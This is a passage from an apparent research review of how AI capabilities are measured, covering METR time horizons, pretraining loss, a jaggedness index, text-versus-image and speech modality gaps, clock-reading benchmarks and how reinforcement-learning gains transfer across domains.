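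METR needed the longer tasks because its old ones had become too easy. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly all the short and medium tasks, the estimate of where its success rate falls to 50% depends on the few longest ones, so one or two lucky runs can move it by many hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

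Longer tasks take a lot of work to build and to time. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. Errors in those estimates would affect the results for the newest models most, so they could change the trend's slope as well as its level.

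Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Models have improved at designing evaluations, however. Newer ones such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the report that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Two grades on a rating scale are not enough to calculate a doubling time, so the results show that judgment lags behind coding but not whether the gap is growing. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

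### Pretraining loss, a measure without test questions

All the measures so far depend on which tasks people put into a test. Pretraining loss avoids this. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, which produces a base model, and only later use reinforcement learning to make it good at particular kinds of work. The loss is the base model's average error at prediction:

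loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave 50% to one correct token and 25% to another, its average loss on the two is about 1.04. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, here about 2.8, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Loss is measured without an answer key or a pass mark, so small improvements remain visible.

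In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found no matching break in either the ECI or its own capability index. Three METR researchers suggested a reason in December. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length, and improving at this can raise benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have improved more through better use of tokens in some periods and more through better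 prediction in others, which would keep the indices rising fairly steadily. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports.

Loss also fails to capture much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Techkoll quotes Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the company's ECI scores while hardly changing the loss. A model could therefore become much better at mathematics and programming without any sign of it in its loss.

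The sudden drop may also reflect OpenAI's history more than the general pace of AI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied all the research it had accumulated in that time at once. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Its loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, which METR says may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies used different data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

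OpenAI's sample also consists entirely of code from one company, so a better score could come from a broad gain in prediction or from more programming text in the training data. To compare domains, developers would have to publish separate losses for medical notes, legal documents, conversations and other kinds of text.

### Are models becoming less jagged?

Time horizons compare domains by human time. The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose compares them by how a model ranks among people. For each task, it measures how far the model is above or below the human average, in human standard deviations:

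z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Any z above 3 counts as 3, and any z below −3 counts as −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z values. It is 0 if the model has the same z, and so the same standing relative to people, on every task.

The human average on the AIME is 6.24 correct answers out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The human average on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 is 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

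| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z values. The index fell because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles, its weaker task.

Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to illustrate the method, since two tasks are too few to support a broader conclusion. If they had added a third task, such as reading clocks, on which both models scored two standard deviations below people, the index would have risen slightly, from 1.70 to 1.76. The stronger skills would have improved while clock reading did not, widening the gap between them.

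The two human averages also come from different groups, with the mathematics average based on students strong enough to enter the AIME and the puzzle average on a more ordinary sample of people. If the models were compared with typical adults in mathematics, both would probably reach the limit of 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then have an index of about 2.0 and Gemini 3 Pro about 1.3, and the whole change would come from the puzzles.

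Score ceilings also lower the index. A perfect score counts as +2.50 on the AIME and +1.57 on the puzzles, so any model that gets everything right has an index of 0.47. Two models with very different strengths would both have that index once the tests became too easy for them, so a falling index can be a result of saturation.

Whether a profile looks smoother can depend on the unit. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in one domain and 2 minutes in another, and both horizons double five times. With a β of 0.6, the gap between the domains changes as follows.

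| Measure of the gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the horizons | 50 | 50 |
| Difference in human time | 98 minutes | About 52 hours |
| Difference in score on ten-minute tasks | 68 points (88% and 20%) | 16 points (99% and 83%) |

In the weaker domain, AI would be further behind than ever at completing a week's work, even though its scores had nearly caught up with those in the stronger domain.

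Computer use fits this pattern in the 2025 comparison, since its lag stayed roughly constant. Self-driving was falling behind by any measure of horizon, so a profile that included it would have become more jagged. The late-2026 results show improvement on tasks that call for judgment, but not how fast it is happening. There is no good evidence yet that profiles are becoming smoother in general. Repeating the 2025 comparison on current models would provide better evidence, with measured human times and enough long tasks in each domain to keep scores for the strongest skills below the maximum.

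## Experiments that put the same question in text, images and speech

In METR's 2025 comparison, models that operated a computer by looking at the screen were about two years behind models doing mathematics. Poor vision might explain the gap, but so might poor planning or harder tasks. Comparing an image benchmark with a text benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because the tests also differ in content, difficulty and scoring.

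A better experiment gives a model the same question twice, once as text and once in another modality, such as an image or a recording. The knowledge required and the correct answer stay the same, so any change in score should come from the change of form. Researchers call the difference the modality gap:

modality gap = accuracy with text − accuracy with the same content in another form

Comparing scores across formats works only if each version of the question contains the same information, which is hard to arrange. For instance, the word "card" can refer to any card, but a picture of a card shows a particular one.

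### Pictures in place of words

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced individual words with pictures in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to pick out words that a picture could show, such as "cards" or "gas tank", and an image generator to draw them. The resulting benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

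All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points and by 19.6 on average. To find out why, the researchers ran two further tests on nine of the models. First they restored the words and added blank white images to make the input just as long. Accuracy stayed within a point of the text score, so the longer input did not cause the drop. When they then used images of the written words instead of pictures of the objects, seven of the nine models lost at most 7 points. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 98.0% with text, 97.6% with images of words and 90.3% with pictures of objects. Most of its drop with pictures came from difficulty recognizing the objects or connecting them to the question, and very little came from difficulty reading.

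A family of open models called LLaVA-OV shows how unevenly a stronger model can improve.

| Size (parameters) | Text | Pictures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.9% | 24.7% | 16.2 |
| 7 billion | 71.0% | 30.1% | 40.9 |
| 72 billion | 90.9% | 45.1% | 45.8 |

The largest version scored 50 points higher than the smallest when the questions were given as text, but only 20 points higher when the same questions were given as pictures. The smallest version had the smallest gap between its text and picture scores only because it did poorly on text too.

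Across the open models whose training compute is public, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gap about 2.8 points smaller. At that rate, cutting the gap by 15 points would take more than 200,000 times as much compute. But compute explained only about a quarter of the variation, and the models also differed in data and design, so a developer can't use this trend to predict how scaling up a particular model would change its gap.

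Reasoning models had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Hua and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may partly explain the smaller gap. Another possible explanation is that reasoning models score higher, and the same loss of ability lowers a score by fewer points when it is near the maximum. Two models come in both standard and "Thinking" versions, which can be compared to check this. The last column gives the factor by which the pictures reduced the odds of a correct answer.

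| Model | Text | Pictures | Gap (points) | Odds cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.2% | 57.1% | 21.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 92.8% | 80.8% | 12.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 52.3% | 18.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9% | 78.0% | 10.9 | 2.3 |

The Thinking versions score much higher on both the text and picture forms of the question. Their gaps in percentage points are little more than half as large as those of their counterparts, but pictures reduce their odds of answering correctly at least as much. The smaller gap in these two pairs therefore looks like a ceiling effect. Hua and colleagues divided each gap by the text score, but that correction hardly changes the gap for a model scoring near 100%.

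Training on pictures helped. The researchers gave an older model, Qwen2-VL-7B, about 117,000 extra training examples. When the examples were plain text, its gap widened from 23.2 points to 26.8. When pictures replaced some of the words in the same examples, the gap fell to 16.7 and its text scores did not drop. Training on images of written words made the model better at reading such images but no better at questions with pictures of objects.

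### How the choice of questions affects the gap

Hua and colleagues kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash answered it correctly as text, failed when they deleted the pictured words, and succeeded when captions replaced the pictures. The deletion test ensures that the pictures matter. It also makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary questions, many of which a model can answer without those words.

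Keeping only questions that a model solved as text is riskier, because it can create a gap between text and picture scores by chance. Suppose a model gets 80% right in either form, and chance decides which 80%. If a researcher keeps only the questions it got right as text, its text score becomes 100% while its picture score stays at 80%. The researchers left Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they used to filter the questions, out of the comparison, but other models may succeed on the same wordings, especially if they learned from similar data. The caption test tends to narrow the gap, because it removes questions with pictures that Gemini could not describe well enough.

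To see how much the filter mattered, the researchers repeated the deletion and caption tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and ran nine models on the new set of questions. Five of the nine models are shown below.

| Model | Gap, Gemini filter | Gap, GPT filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.4 | 16.0 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 40.9 | 44.6 |

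All nine models kept their rank, and the average gap rose from 16.9 points to 19.0. The Gemini filter therefore didn't create the gap, though a GPT filter has the same weakness in principle. The 4.2-point minimum is much less reliable, because Gemini 3 Flash had an unusually low text score on the first set (92.5%, against 98.3% on the second), which made its gap look small. Its lead over GPT-5.1 nearly disappeared on the second set.

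Unclear pictures may explain some of the remaining gap. When two people identified 213 of the pictures, choosing from four options each time, they got 92% and 89% right. Their mistakes were concentrated in specialized subjects such as virology, so they may not have known the material. But with four or five pictures in each question, even a small share of unclear ones would lower a very strong model's score by several points. Using pictures found online instead of custom-drawn ones lowered accuracy by another 4.6 points on average.

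The SEAM benchmark holds content fixed by a different method, and it gave quite different gaps. It presents chess positions, molecules, music and graphs in both text and images. Across the eight models tested on both SEAM and the picture test, text scores on the two had a correlation of 0.81 and image scores 0.91, but the gaps between text and image scores had a correlation of −0.03.

With eight models, the true correlation between the gaps could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. Subtracting one score from the other also removes the general ability that both share and leaves a lot of noise. Some of the models were also too weak on SEAM to have much of a gap. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, got 30% with text and 35% with images. Still, these results give no evidence that a model's modality gap is consistent across tests, and recognizing a gas tank and reading a chessboard may be separate skills.

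### Models that can read a question but don't work it out

Replacing a few words with pictures mostly tests recognition. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, turned whole questions into images of text and found a different problem. They ran seven models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of input:

- text only
- an image only
- an image with typed instructions
- an image that the model had to transcribe and answer in a single response
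- an image that the model transcribed first, then answered from its own transcript in a new query

The largest gaps were on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The last column of this table comes from a follow-up test in which the image also included an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | Text | Image | Transcribed first | Step-by-step line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% | 87.0% |
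| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% | 70.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 55.1% | 73.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% | Not tested |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.8% when it answered from its own transcripts of the images, so it could read them. When it answered directly from an image, it wrote hardly any working. Its responses averaged 32 characters with images, compared with 617 with text. One problem was to find how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a trail to reach a certain average speed. The model worked through the distances and times and correctly answered 6 miles per hour when given the text, but wrote only "12" when given the image.

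Sun and colleagues then collected the model's correct worked solutions to text questions, paired each with an image of the same question, and trained the model to produce that solution from the image. They left the part of the model that processes images unchanged. After about two hours of training on one graphics processor, the model's score on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. When they trained it on MMLU questions instead, the gap between its text and image scores on GSM8K shrank from 63 points to 9. The model could already do the mathematics, and the unchanged part must already have been passing on the necessary information from the image, so the model mainly learned to write out its working.

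This explanation doesn't fit every model equally well. InternVL3-8B wrote slightly longer answers to GSM8K images than to the text versions (142 words versus 131) but scored 35 points lower on the images. On MMLU it wrote far more with images, often because it copied out the question before answering. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate a failure to reason from other causes. They also found that transcribing the question first made GPT-5.2 much worse, so transcription is not a general remedy.

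A model can score low because it isn't using an ability it has, and this can happen with text too. Pixtral-12B solved only 3.8% of the problems from text, but 73.2% from images once the image told it to think step by step. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95% both with text and with an image alone, but 4% when the question was in an image and the instructions were typed. Someone who saw only the 4% might think the model couldn't read or couldn't do arithmetic. A later version could gain 60 or even 90 points just by writing out its working, without having learned any mathematics.

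Changing the font also moved accuracy by up to 38 points, with handwriting lowering it the most. When Sun and colleagues asked two models just to transcribe the handwriting, the models got only 1 to 6% of the words wrong. Illegible letters are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although one misread digit can make an answer wrong.

Images of real documents produced the opposite result. On questions about scientific papers, all five models tested did better with pictures of the pages than with the extracted text. GPT-5.2 scored 77% with the pictures and 52% with the text. Sun and colleagues think models have seen many such pages in training. But the pages also show figures and layout that the extracted text lacks, so this comparison controls for content less strictly than the others.

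### Strong models and legible text

By September 2026 there was evidence that at least two leading models could answer questions about plain text equally well when it was shown as an image. Li and Shi (2026), in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on invented facts, such as the weight of a device that doesn't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. They put up to 48 facts on a page, as text or as an image of the text, and asked for one number. Both models answered correctly every time in both forms. When the images were deliberately blurred, accuracy was 15% with one fact and 25% with 48, so the test could detect a failure to read.

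Because both models had already scored about as high as the test allowed, Li and Shi also asked them to find six of the facts and add up the numbers in them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% with text and 99% with images. Claude Opus 4.7, with its extended thinking turned off, scored 82.5% with text and 100% with images. Li and Shi suspect that reading from an image led Claude to write down the numbers before adding them. If so, image input made Claude work more carefully, the opposite of its effect on Qwen3-VL-8B.

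This agrees with the picture experiment, in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on images of words and 6 to 8 points on pictures of objects. Recent strong models seem to read clean text in an image about as well as typed text, but still do worse with pictures of objects.

GPT-5.2 may be an exception. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave more than 30 models 1,500 questions as typed text and as images of text. GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower on the images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 1.6 points lower. On the 500 questions that involved no other picture, which came from MMLU, GPT-5.2 fell from 83.2% with text to 70.2% with images. Sun and colleagues had found a drop of only 1.4 points for the same model on MMLU, from a text score of 92.3%. The two teams used different sets of questions, but the nine-point difference in text scores suggests that they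 may also have run the model with different settings. Whatever the cause, a single published gap for GPT-5.2 could mislead. Larger models did not always have smaller gaps either. InternVL3.5-241B lost 13.7 points, while the far smaller MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost 0.3.

Li and Shi limit their conclusion to legible sentences. They cite CrossMath, an experiment in which a model had to solve arithmetic puzzles laid out on a grid. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 92.8% when the grid was a text table and 12.4% when it was an image, although the model could read the characters. The CrossMath researchers attribute the gap to the image format itself. Li and Shi argue that the model had difficulty working out the two-dimensional arrangement, since their own models had no trouble with sentences. A computer screen is also arranged in two dimensions, so the same weakness could hold back computer use.

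Strong models can also leave out things they have perceived. When Li and Shi asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for thorough reviews of long recordings and papers, the reviews covered 65% of the facts on a checklist, while the model's own transcripts of the same material contained 99.9%. Writing the review from the transcript in a separate step raised coverage to 77%, but letting the model think longer in a single step made almost no difference. The checklist came from a transcript by the same model, which inflates the 99.9% figure, but 361 of the 362 facts missing from the reviews were in the transcripts.

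### Speech

With spoken questions, the gap depends heavily on how much reasoning the question needs. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that accept speech with the text models they were built from. Qwen2.5-Omni scored an average of 3.1 points below its text model on six common benchmarks, most of which need little reasoning, but 19.7 points below it on mathematics questions. The table gives the mathematics scores by school level.

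| Level | Text model | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | TextPro-SLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 82.1% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 81.4% |
| High school | 81.3% | 62.6% | 59.7% | 77.8% |
| College | 80.4% | 47.8% | 30.4% | 69.6% |

The text model did about equally well at every level, but the college questions became much harder when they were spoken. Long formulas may be difficult to follow by ear, or a small error in hearing may matter more when the solution has many steps. The researchers also limited the models to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer solutions.

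TextPro-SLM, the researchers' own system, converts speech into a transcript and adds a compact summary of how the words sounded. Its average gap in mathematics was 5.0 points. This suggests that much of the problem lies in how the sound reaches the language model. However, the researchers also trained their system to imitate the text model's answers, which helped a great deal on the common benchmarks.

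This design doesn't isolate the effect of modality as cleanly as the image experiments, because the spoken and typed questions go to different models. Speech training may have weakened a model's mathematics or improved other skills. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, Kimi-Audio scored 14.8 points higher than its text model, which the switch to spoken questions alone can hardly explain. Giving the speech model the same questions in typed form would separate the effect of modality from the effect of training.

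Recording quality also matters. Li and Shi played 24 invented facts to Qwen2.5-Omni in a robotic computer voice, and it answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 96% from text. With two clearer voices, it answered all of them correctly. The gap between the robotic voice and text was only three answers, but it shows how a bad recording could be mistaken for a weakness in understanding speech.

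### Clocks and other visual tasks

Some visual tasks have no fair text version. Describing the angles of a clock's hands, for example, would do the hardest part of reading the clock for the model. For these tasks, researchers have to compare models with people instead.

ClockBench, created by Alek Safar, consists of 180 analog clock faces. According to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026), the best of eleven models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly when the benchmark launched in September 2025, while five people averaged 89.1%. The top score had risen to 50.1% when Stanford HAI contrasted misread clocks with Gemini Deep Think's olympiad gold medal, and it reached 66.7% a year after launch.

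The contrast between olympiad and clock-reading results remains, but it is shrinking quickly. The best clock-reading score rose by 53 points in a year and is now about 22 points below the human average. The comparison also uses the best result on each test, so it doesn't show how any one model performs on both.

More reasoning did not seem to help with clocks, at least in the older models. An undated leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, lists the standard version of Qwen3-VL 235B at 39.4% and its Thinking version at 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 High, which reasons at length, scored 11.1%. If a model has misjudged where the hands are, reasoning for longer won't correct the mistake. Training for long reasoning could therefore have helped models win olympiad medals while doing little for their clock reading, though the paired versions may differ in other ways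 too.

The recent rise could come from better vision in general or from practice with clocks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* notes that the full set of clock faces is private, so models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. But a developer could train a model on other clock faces, since a simple program can draw any number of them with known times. The score also depends on the choice of clocks. On an earlier test that mixed clocks with gauges, GPT-4o scored 54.8%, four times the best score at ClockBench's launch.

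Clocks are not typical of all visual tasks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw floor plans of apartments from about 20 photographs each. Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human baseline of 0.586, on a scale from 0 for random plans to 1 for perfect ones. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer questions about scientific images and can use tools to inspect them. Gemini 4 Carbon also leads there, with 103 of the 161 questions (64%) answered correctly in all three attempts. Inspecting the images more didn't reliably help there either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored almost the same.

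Researchers can also hold the content fixed when testing whether models can draw a clock, which is a separate problem from reading one. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked image generators for three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and described the times in different ways. Among 20 current models, 34% of images had all three clocks right when the request gave the times in digits, 30% when it described the hand positions in words, and 75% when it included a drawn clock face as a reference. All-or-nothing scoring lowers these figures, as it does for tasks with many steps. A model with a 70% chance of drawing each clock correctly would get all three right about 34% of the time.

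These generators did much better with a picture than with text. They may only have copied the hands from the reference, which doesn't require knowing what time they show. But the 75% result shows that most of the failures with digits came from turning a time into hand positions rather than from drawing the hands.

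## Training experiments on how far gains spread

Training experiments help test whether models have one general ability or many separate skills that developers improve at the same time. Tables of scores can't distinguish these possibilities, but in an experiment the researchers control what changes. They make identical copies of a model, train each copy on a different domain, and test every copy on every domain. If the copy trained on mathematics also scores higher at programming, the mathematics training caused the gain, but it may have done so without improving the model's reasoning.

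### Two ways to reward an answer

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the final answer against a key or runs the code. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training then adjusts the model to make rewarded attempts more likely. In GRPO, a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and the strength of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others:

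advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training can therefore build only on answers the model already finds occasionally.

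Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so developers use a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which ones they would prefer. It scores each response as a whole.

### Similar gains from very different training

A model trained by RLVR on mathematics differs from one trained on conversation in both its prompts and its reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. Most of their runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter model. Each run used 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, web questions (mostly on science and engineering), chat requests, or a mixture of these. A run took about three hours on eight GPUs.

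The table gives results on three tests. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. In AlpacaEval 2, another model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the tested model's share of wins, corrected for response length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
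| Web questions, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

HumanEval scores rose by at least 19 points in every run, although the mathematics and web prompts included almost no programming. The highest and lowest scores after training, 84.2% and 78.0%, differ by ten problems, which could be chance. Chat training raised MATH-500 scores about as much as mathematics training, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training did slightly better on the harder AIME problems, raising the score from 7.7% to 14.3%, while chat training raised it to 11.7%.

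Conversation scores depended on both the prompts and the reward. Replacing the verifier with a reward model on the same mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, and then replacing the mathematics prompts with chat prompts added 26.9 more. An existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many verifiable prompts still fell short, at 30.3%.

The size of the gap in conversation scores depends on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced their usual judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the score fell to 8.9% after training on mathematics with a verifier and to 21.9% after training on chat with a reward model. Chat training still led to the higher score, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13.

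Gains also did not spread to programming in another model family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, started at 54.9% on HumanEval and ended between 54.3% and 56.7% in the four runs. It still improved at conversation, from 20.8% to 35.1% after chat training. Unlike the Qwen model, it had already been trained to follow instructions. Either that or the difference in family could explain why its programming score barely changed.

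### Domains that gained little from the others

Other experiments found that some domains benefit from almost any training, while others need training in that domain. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. One domain was logic problems about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, and another was puzzles drawn from a collection of 36 types.

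| Training domain | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

Every kind of training raised the mathematics score by at least 18 points, but only logic training made the model good at the logic problems.

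Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar division among six domains when they trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains. Logic, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program does without running it) improved mainly after training on the same domain. Even within mathematics and code, easier tests gained more from training on other domains than hard ones such as the AIME did.

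Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any later training could bring out those skills. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but neither team tested it by varying the pretraining data.

Training can also lower scores in other domains. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model only on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture, it scored higher on AIME (21.7% instead of 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval (73.1% instead of 82.3%).

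The order of training also affects scores. In experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science. Mixing the domains during training avoided most of the loss in performance.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) concluded that mathematics training helps with puzzles but hurts coding. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, its average on two puzzle tests rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, and its average on two coding tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. However, the coding decline came entirely from MBPP, where the score fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. On HumanEval, the other set of short programming problems, the score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%.

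A general loss of programming skill can't explain a rise on one of the two tests. The template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues took a model trained on logic puzzles and tested it on MBPP with three templates. It scored 3.0%, 51.8% or 64.4%, depending on the template. They didn't repeat this check on the model trained on mathematics, so it's unclear how much coding skill that model lost, if any.

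### More favorable results, and a disagreement about mathematics

Gains from training spread further in *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of programs that generate over 100 kinds of problems. After Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on algorithmic tasks, its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Logic training added 13.3 points on a set of pattern-recognition tasks. A few scores fell slightly, including a drop of about 2 points on abstract visual puzzles presented as text.

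The 21.8-point gain in algebra from training on games is hard to attribute to better reasoning, because the model made little progress at the games themselves. It may have learned something simpler that also helps in algebra, such as how to set out an answer. The training gave a small extra reward for correct formatting, and rewards rose sharply at the start as the model learned to format its answers correctly.

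Gains on established tests were smaller. After practice on the library's mathematics problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH and a Llama model of similar size gained 1.1. Each model gained only 0.5 points on GSM8K.

Researchers also disagree about whether mathematics is a good domain to train on for broad improvement. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found it among the worst. In their experiments with small models, training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with only 5.0 for training on mathematics. The gain from tables also conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' finding that simulation needs its own training, although both teams took most of their problems from the same collection.

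*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the opposite for mathematics. It calculates a minimum accuracy that a trained model should reach on new problems, and compares this across four domains. The trained model improved on the original in nine of the twelve pairings of a training domain with a different test domain, and training on mathematics helped in all three other domains. The studies used different models, tests and amounts of training, so they don't support a fixed ranking of domains by how well gains from training in them transfer.

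### New skills or skills that were already there

A higher score after training could mean that the model learned something new or that an existing skill became more reliable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls these creation and elicitation, and points out that the score alone doesn't show which happened.

To tell them apart, researchers often compare how models do when they have many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If every attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then:

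pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly makes models more likely to solve on the first attempt problems they could already solve given many. They found that trained models do better than the original models when each has few attempts, but that the original models catch up or overtake them when each has many. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, which gives it an 81% chance of solving it within 32 attempts. If training raises the single-attempt chance to 50%, the single-attempt score rises by 45 percentage points, even though the original model could usually solve the problem within 32 attempts.

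Yin and colleagues' results on 90 AIME problems partly agree.

| Model | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.7% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| After mathematics with a verifier | 14.3% | 19.2% | 23.8% | 38.9% |

The trained model solved about as many problems in one attempt as the original did in three. With 32 attempts, the trained model solved only five more problems than the original, and on the 2026 exam alone the original did better. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that progress came mainly from problems that the model could already solve within 16 attempts before training.

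Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of training depended on the task and the size of the model. On the AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one when both had 64 attempts, but the original 32-billion-parameter model never did. On logic-grid puzzles, training extended the range of puzzles that models of both sizes could solve. They regard this as evidence of new skill, since such puzzles are probably rare in pretraining data.

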